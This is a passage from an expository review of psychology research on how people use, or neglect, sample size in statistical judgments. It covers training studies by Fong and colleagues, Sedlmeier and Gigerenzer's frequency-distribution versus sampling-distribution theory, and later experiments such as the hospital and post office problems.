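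Coin tosses are another difficulty for the theory. They are plainly a matter of chance, yet nearly half the people in Evans and Dusoir's first experiment almost always ignored the number of tosses. Recognising chance may be necessary for using sample size, but it can't be enough, because someone can know that a result was partly luck without knowing that luck has less effect on the average of a large sample.

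### What counts as a statistical answer

The same distinction affects how to read the open-ended studies. Fong and colleagues scored each answer as non-statistical, poor statistical or good statistical. A poor statistical answer only had to mention luck, chance or sample size in some relevant way, even if the reasoning was wrong. This category included answers based on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. A good statistical answer had to identify the samples and use the statistical principle correctly.

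In one problem, a traveller named Keith played two slot machines for a few minutes each and rejected the advice of an old man who had played them for years. A good answer was that Keith had only a handful of plays to go on. One answer scored as poor was that each man had been lucky on a different machine, so neither machine was likely to be better. The respondent had recognised the role of chance but had given a few minutes' play the same weight as years of it.

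The two scores can differ widely. In another of the experiments, people explained why a traveller who had a superb first meal at a restaurant was usually disappointed on returning. In one version, the traveller picked the dish by dropping a pencil on a Japanese menu they couldn't read. Of 42 students with no training in statistics, about half of those who read this version gave a statistical answer, against 5% of those who read a version without the pencil. But only about 10% of this group's statistical answers were good, or roughly one student's. Among 33 technical staff at a research laboratory, most of them scientists with doctorates, about 80% gave statistical answers with or without the pencil, and nearly 80% of those answers were good.

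A good answer to these problems shows only that the person knew which sample deserved more trust. None of the problems required people to say how much more, so the answers can't show whether people give sample size its proper weight.

### Teaching the principle

If people already have the intuition, a little teaching should help them use it more widely. Fong and colleagues tested this with 347 adults and high-school students in New Jersey. Some read an explanation of the law of large numbers and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. Others studied three worked examples about everyday events. A third group did both, which took about 25 minutes. The participants then answered 15 problems to which the law applied.

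| Training | Statistical answers | Share of these that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence reminder of the law | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that the share of good answers doubled, from about 23% to 46%. The reminder alone had almost no effect, so the teaching must have done more than bring a familiar rule to mind. The teaching helped about equally with random, objective and subjective problems. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, worked examples about one type of problem helped just as much with the other two. Fong and colleagues conclude that people reason with an abstract rule rather than a separate rule for each topic. They add that testing people straight after the lesson probably made it easier for them to apply the rule to other types of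 problem.

On three of the seven problems where people could wrongly complain that a sample was too small, about 16% of trained people did so, compared with about 10% of the untrained. In one of these problems, a scout who had watched a basketball player for two games praised his general skill, for which there was plenty of evidence, and said that he played badly under pressure, for which there was very little. Of the people who thought there was too little evidence of skill, none gave a good statistical answer about the claim that he played badly under pressure. They seem to have learned to object to small samples without learning how to tell when a sample is too small.

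To test people away from the classroom, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, some at the start of term and others at the end, and presented the call as a survey about sport. One question asked why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. A statistical explanation came from 16% of the men called at the start of term and 37% of those called at the end. But the course made no difference to answers about whether the stronger squash player is better off with a five-point or a one-point tie-breaker. The squash question depends directly on sample size, whereas the baseball question requires only the idea of an unusually lucky year. Longer study may have a greater effect, as Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett reported large effects of graduate training in psychology and medicine in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*.

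Fong and colleagues deliberately avoided problems as hard as Kahneman and Tversky's, and warn that a short lesson may help only with problems that some untrained people can already answer. A later experiment by Bishop, Thompson and Parker, *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, included harder ones. They gave 100 people with some university education in science or social science a game in which two groups of simulated data appeared side by side. In half of the 80 rounds, the groups came from populations whose averages differed by 0.3 standard deviations, and in the other half the populations had the same average. Players could answer when they saw ten points per group or wait while the number doubled repeatedly, up to 320. The gap between the groups' averages typically differs from its true value by 0.45 standard deviations with ten points per group, which is more than the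 difference players were looking for, and by 0.08 with 320.

Players earned more in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20, and more than a third said they had learned to wait for larger samples. But they did no better on a written quiz after the game than before it, when they answered just under two of six sample-size questions correctly. Guessing would give 1.5 correct answers. Even those who said they had learned to wait averaged 2.3 correct answers before the game and 1.9 after it. On questions modelled on the hospital problem, the most common answer both times was that sample size made no difference.

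The experiment could have missed a small improvement. If a third of the players had learned and each of those had gained one quiz point, the planned analysis would have detected the gain only about half the time. The game also relied on experience alone, whereas Fong and colleagues explained the rule and how to apply it.

Some of the wrong answers to the quiz didn't look like neglect of sample size. One question asked whether animals had been poisoned, and the most common answer was to test more of them. This was correct for people who were told the sample had ten animals. Those who were told it had 160 already had overwhelming evidence, but most of them still asked to test another 100.

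## The view that people can answer one kind of sample-size question and not another

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer proposed that people use sample size when they judge a single sample but ignore it when they judge how the results of many samples vary. They accept that other features of a problem also affect the answers, but think this difference explains much of the conflict between the earlier experiments.

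In their view, people rely on the empirical law of large numbers, the intuition that a larger sample generally gives a more accurate estimate of the population's average. Gerolamo Cardano and Edmund Halley appealed to this idea before Jacob Bernoulli proved the first law of large numbers, and Bernoulli himself wrote that "even the stupidest man" knows it by instinct. The modern theorem describes what happens as a sample grows without limit, whereas the empirical law covers the samples people compare in experiments, of, say, 15 and 45. But the empirical law is a rule of thumb with exceptions. If one person tosses a fair coin twice and another tosses one three times, the person with two tosses gets closer to an even split 50% of the time and the person with three only 37.5% of the time, because three tosses can't split evenly.

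In what Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer call a frequency-distribution task, people judge how well one sample's average or proportion matches the population's. In a sampling-distribution task, they judge how the averages or proportions of many samples spread out. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer argue that the empirical law of large numbers is enough to solve frequency-distribution tasks but not sampling-distribution tasks.

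### The post office problem

A problem from Well, Pollatsek and Boyce (1990), *Understanding the Effects of Sample Size on the Variability of the Mean*, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of question. American men register for the draft at a local post office when they turn 18, and the office records their heights. The national average is 5 feet 9 inches. Post office A registers 25 men a day and post office B registers 100.

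In the frequency-distribution version, the men registered yesterday, and people judge which office's average height was closer to the national average. In the sampling-distribution version, the offices register men every day for a year, and people judge which office had more days with an average height of 6 feet or more. In both versions, people can also answer that there is no reason to expect a difference.

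The answer is B for yesterday's average and A for the year. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the daily averages have a standard deviation of 2 cm at A and 1 cm at B, and B's average is closer to the population mean on about 70% of days. Someone who believes that larger samples are more accurate can choose B straight away. According to Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, choosing A for the year requires knowing that averages of 25 men vary more from day to day than averages of 100, which isn't part of the empirical law.

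### The review of earlier experiments

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer collected all the studies they knew of in which people chose between the larger sample, the smaller sample and no difference. They counted each separate group of participants as a study, which gave 35 studies from eight articles.

| Task | Studies | Median correct | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency distribution | 6 | 76% | 56–87% |
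| Sampling distribution | 29 | 33% | 7–59% |

The two ranges barely overlap, and Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer knew of no other factor that separated the results so clearly. Only one of the studies, an unpublished one that Sedlmeier ran in 1994, set out to compare the two tasks, and its results (75% and 32%) were almost the same as the medians. But six studies are not many, and groups from the same article tend to share materials and methods, so the 35 results are not independent.

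People don't seem to have been guessing on sampling-distribution tasks, although the median score was 33%, which is what picking one of three answers at random would produce. If they had been guessing, about a third would have chosen each answer, but 56% of Kahneman and Tversky's students chose "about the same". The scores would also have clustered around 33% instead of ranging from 7% to 59%. On the year-long post office problem, only three of 36 people answered correctly, and guessing would produce a score that low about once in 2,000 attempts. Most of the others said that there was no reason to expect a difference, so they seem to have had a definite but mistaken belief.

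Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also reviewed 35 studies of frequency-distribution tasks that mostly used other measures, such as confidence ratings and numerical estimates. In a 1956 paper by Irwin, Smith and Mayfield, for example, people made estimates from samples of cards and were more confident with the larger sample in all 24 comparisons. The median effect size across the studies was 0.43, medium to large by the usual standards. People largely neglected sample size in only four of the studies. In one of the four, Evans and Pollard (1985) asked people for the odds that an average IQ was above or below 100. Sample size had a large effect on the answers when the scores appeared as blocks of numbers, but none when they appeared as bar graphs.

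The count of four favors the theory because it leaves out one of Kunda and Nisbett's studies, in which the average effect was 0.08, below the 0.1 that conventionally counts as small. More importantly, the review includes no sampling-distribution tasks with the same measures. These studies therefore show that people often use sample size when judging one sample, but they don't show that people would stop using it if asked about many samples.

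### Drawing the wrong distribution

The theory may also explain the 1972 height task, in which people drew the same distribution of average heights for every sample size. Later studies found the same result, and found that the distributions were too wide even for the smallest sample. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suggest that people drew the heights of individual men instead of averages. This would produce both errors, because individual heights vary about as much in small samples as in large ones, and more than averages do.

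Sedlmeier tested this in 1994 with the heights of Israeli soldiers. He asked 55 people to draw the distribution of average heights for samples of 20 and of 200, and another 56 to draw the distribution of individual heights for the same two sample sizes. The median drawings were virtually identical in all four conditions, though ignoring sample size was correct only for individual heights. Representativeness also predicts that drawings of averages won't change with sample size, but it gives no particular reason for them to match drawings of individual heights.

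Well and colleagues found a similar confusion when they asked 21 people who had failed the year-long post office problem to recall it. Eleven described a question about the men in one sample, and only three remembered that it was about the averages of many samples. For those eleven, "no difference" may have been a sensible answer, since roughly the same share of individual men will be over 6 feet at both offices. Well and colleagues didn't test the memory of people who had answered correctly, so it is unclear how far the misreading caused the failures. The hospital problem is also harder to misread this way, because a figure like 60% boys can only describe a group of babies.

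Well and colleagues then corrected this confusion by showing the same 21 people a computer drawing samples of ten men and plotting each sample's average height. The interviewer made sure they understood the difference between individual heights and sample averages, and saw that the averages varied less. Even so, 16 of the 21 thought that averages of 100 men would vary as much as averages of ten. This fits Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's claim that people have no intuition about how averages vary, but it also shows that people who can tell the two distributions apart may still get the answer wrong.

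Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found one exception among the drawing studies. In a 1968 experiment by Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards, the distributions people constructed for samples of three, five and eight changed with sample size. The experiment used poker chips to represent the probabilities, whereas the other studies described the problem in words.

### One day and a whole year

Evans and Dusoir's one-day version of the hospital problem is a frequency-distribution task by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's definition, and the original year-long version is a sampling-distribution task. But both versions have the same answer, because the expected count for a year is 365 times the probability for one day. If people find the one-day question easier, the reason must be how they understand the questions.

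Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer considered whether people might treat the year as 365 separate one-day questions. They argued that people usually don't, because the intuition applies to a single average and not to a distribution of averages. But this reason is the claim in dispute. Evans and Dusoir's simpler explanation, that the year-long question takes more steps, also predicts the same difference.

The one-day question is also about a sampling distribution, since the probability that a day's births are more than 60% boys is the share of the sampling distribution above 60%. The same is true of the empirical law itself. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer justify it partly by the fact that the variance of an average is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the individual values and n the sample size. They also cite Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a sample's average misses the population's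 by ε or more:

P(miss of at least ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²).

The limit falls as n rises. Both results describe how averages vary across samples, which is what people supposedly can't grasp. Someone can believe that larger samples are more accurate without knowing why, so this isn't a contradiction. But it means that the two tasks differ in how people see them, and the mathematics can't show which task a given question is.

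Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offer an evolutionary reason why people might have one intuition without the other. Animals and people constantly have to make estimates from a single set of observations, but rarely need to compare the averages of many sets. Bumblebees, for instance, respond to both the average and the variability of the nectar in different flowers. The explanation is speculative, and Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer knew of no research on how animals use sample size in sampling distributions.

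Keren and Lewis replied to the theory in *Even Bernoulli Might Have Been Wrong* (2000), whose title refers to Bernoulli's remark about the stupidest man. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer answered in the same volume of the journal with *Was Bernoulli wrong?* (2000).

### Questions about the middle and questions about extremes

The two versions of the post office problem differ both in the number of samples and in what people have to judge. One is about which average is closer to the national figure, and the other is about unusually high averages. Well and colleagues separated these two differences by adding a question that covered a year but concerned the middle of the distribution.

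| Question | People | Correct | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday: whose average was closer to the national average? | 75 | 56% | 40% |
| Year: who had more days with an average between 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet? | 39 | 50% | 41% |
| Year: who had more days with an average of 6 feet or more? | 36 | 8% | 67% |

Asking about a year instead of one day made little difference when the question was about the middle, but asking about the extremes instead of the middle had a very large effect. Well and colleagues drew the same distinction between individual scores and averages as Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer later did, but concluded that it didn't explain their own results. In their view, people understand that the average of a larger sample is more likely to resemble the population's but don't see what this implies about how much averages vary. The step people miss is that any day outside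 the middle range has an unusually high or low average, so the office with more days in the middle must have fewer at the extremes.

In a typical year, the two post offices would have equal counts on both year-long questions. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, post office A would record an average of 6 feet or more about once in 40 years, and B practically never. Almost every day at both offices would fall in the middle range. A person with a good sense of how little averages vary could therefore reasonably have said that there was no difference. This flaw makes the year-long questions a poor match for the one about yesterday, but it can't explain the gap between 50% and 8%, because both year-long questions have it.

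Some people answered the question about the middle correctly for a bad reason. In another experiment, Well and colleagues had people choose an explanation for their answer. Of the 40 who answered correctly, 18 said that larger samples are more likely to resemble the population, and 12 said that a few very tall or short men have less influence on a larger sample's average. But nine said that a larger sample's average is more variable because the sample has more opportunity for extremes. A larger sample's average is actually less variable, and their reasoning should have led them to choose the other post office. If the same share of the correct answers in the table came from this mistake, about 39% of people would still have answered correctly for a better reason, compared with 8% who got the question about extremes right.

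The same mistake appears in Finch's *Explaining the Law of Large Numbers* (1998), in which 40 psychology students discussed the statement that a large sample "meant smaller variance in the results". Five said that it meant larger variance, typically because a large sample includes more kinds of people. A larger sample does tend to have a wider range, but each extreme score counts for less in its average. Another 12 students, ten of them postgraduates, said that sample size has no effect on variance. This is correct if "variance" means the spread of individual scores, and 11 of the 12 also offered another interpretation. The word is ambiguous in the way that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's distinction would suggest, and students who knew more were better at noticing the ambiguity.

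### Direct tests of the distinction

Sedlmeier (1998), in *The distribution matters*, compared the two tasks and asked about extremes in both, which removed the difficulty with the post office problem. He used several problems, including the hospital problem.

| Participants | One-day version correct | Year-long version correct |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 46% of 26 | 20% of 20 |
| Demonstration, American students | 73% of 11 | 55% of 11 |
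| Demonstration, German students | 60% of 20 | 30% of 20 |

The demonstrations tested whether people had misunderstood the year-long question. Participants watched a computer draw a day's births and work out the proportion of boys. Those who would answer year-long questions also watched the daily proportions build up into a distribution. The computer used only one sample size, so it didn't reveal the answer. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer had already described a similar check in 1997. Across three problems, people solved 73% of the frequency-distribution tasks and 39% of the sampling-distribution tasks, and the two researchers concluded that misunderstanding couldn't explain the difference.

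That check had only 11 people in each group, probably the American students in the table. Their scores of 73% and 55% on the hospital problem correspond to eight and six people. Combining the American and German groups gives 20 of 31 for the one-day version and 12 of 31 for the year-long one, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Scores on both versions were also higher with a demonstration than without one, so some of the earlier errors may have been misunderstandings after all.

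In a third study, Sedlmeier tried to help people by starting with an easier question. Sixteen people first judged whether 10 or 100 coins, emptied from an urn, would give the more accurate result, and 75% answered correctly. They were then asked which would give over 60% heads more often, repeatedly emptying an urn of 10 coins or one of 40. This time 38% were right, compared with 27% of 15 people who had not seen the easier question. Four of the 16 wrongly chose the 40-coin urn, which nobody in the other group did. All four had correctly chosen 100 coins on the easier question. They may have carried over that answer without the reasoning behind it, although the change from a question about accuracy to one about extreme results could also have misled them.

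Two experiments published in 2015 found that students did no better on the one-day version of the hospital problem than on the year-long one. In the first, 65 education students answered both versions, and neither the version nor the order made a difference. In the second, 181 psychology students answered while some of them held a pattern of dots in memory. If people solve the one-day version by intuition, as Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer claim, the memory task should hardly affect their answers to it. The task had no reliable effect on either version. But without it, only 24% of students solved the one-day version and 23% the year-long one, so there was little sign that they had the intuition. The students had taken a statistics course and read the problems in Dutch, and the translation may have made the one-day version harder than Sedlmeier's. Even so, the larger experiment did not find the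 clear gap between versions that Sedlmeier's theory predicts.

An older experiment also fits the theory poorly. Jones and Harris (1982) asked people to compare three sample sizes in one task of each kind and found no difference between the two tasks, as Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer acknowledge. Results also varied widely within the frequency-distribution tasks. When Jones and Harris asked about a Galton board, a box in which balls fall at random into two equal slots, 94% of people said that more balls would give a proportion closer to the expected one. In a problem about counters, only 22% used sample size. This 72-point gap between two tasks of the same kind is larger than the 43-point gap between the medians in the review. Handling the board beforehand roughly doubled the share of correct answers in the two tasks with three sample sizes.

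Lem and colleagues (2011), in *Sample Size Neglect*, reviewed the literature again and pointed to many features of the tasks and participants that may explain the different scores. The number of samples is probably one of them, but experiments that vary only this number have had inconsistent results.

### How much weight people give to sample size

People can use the empirical law to decide which of two samples to trust more, but not how much more to trust it. Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman (2007), in *Intuitive t tests*, measured this by asking 203 undergraduates to compare pairs of products and say how confident they were that one was better. The products differed in their average ratings, the number of raters and the standard deviation of the ratings. The researchers chose the values so that raising the difference in averages or the number of raters, or changing the standard deviation, had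 the same effect on statistical power, the chance that a test would detect a real difference. Someone reasoning like a statistician should therefore have given all three equal weight.

The students gave most weight to the averages, less to the number of raters and very little to the standard deviation. Showing them the individual ratings didn't help. Each average came from a single sample, so on this view the students should have had the right intuition. They used sample size, but gave it much too little weight.

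People may neglect the standard deviation partly because they don't notice it. Kramer, Telfer and Towler (2017), in *Visual Comparison of Two Data Sets*, showed 165 people one graph each of memory scores for 20 children who had drunk water and 20 who had drunk a fictional "Brain Juice". Only the difference between the averages affected how large people thought the improvement was. When 33 students each saw 16 graphs, they also took the spread into account. Obrecht's students saw the spread change too, but as a number, which may have been easier to overlook than scattered dots.

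Researchers can badly misjudge the effect of sample size even when the question states the sample size. *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* quotes a question from Tversky and Kahneman's 1971 paper about an experiment with 20 participants and a significant result (z = 2.23). Researchers had to estimate the probability that a further ten participants, tested separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. Most said about 85%, and only nine of 84 gave a figure between 40% and 60%. If the true effect is as large as the observed one, the expected z for ten participants is 2.23/√2 = 1.58, which is below the significance threshold of 1.645, so the probability is about 47%. The question is about a single new sample, but answering it correctly requires knowing how much results vary between samples that small.
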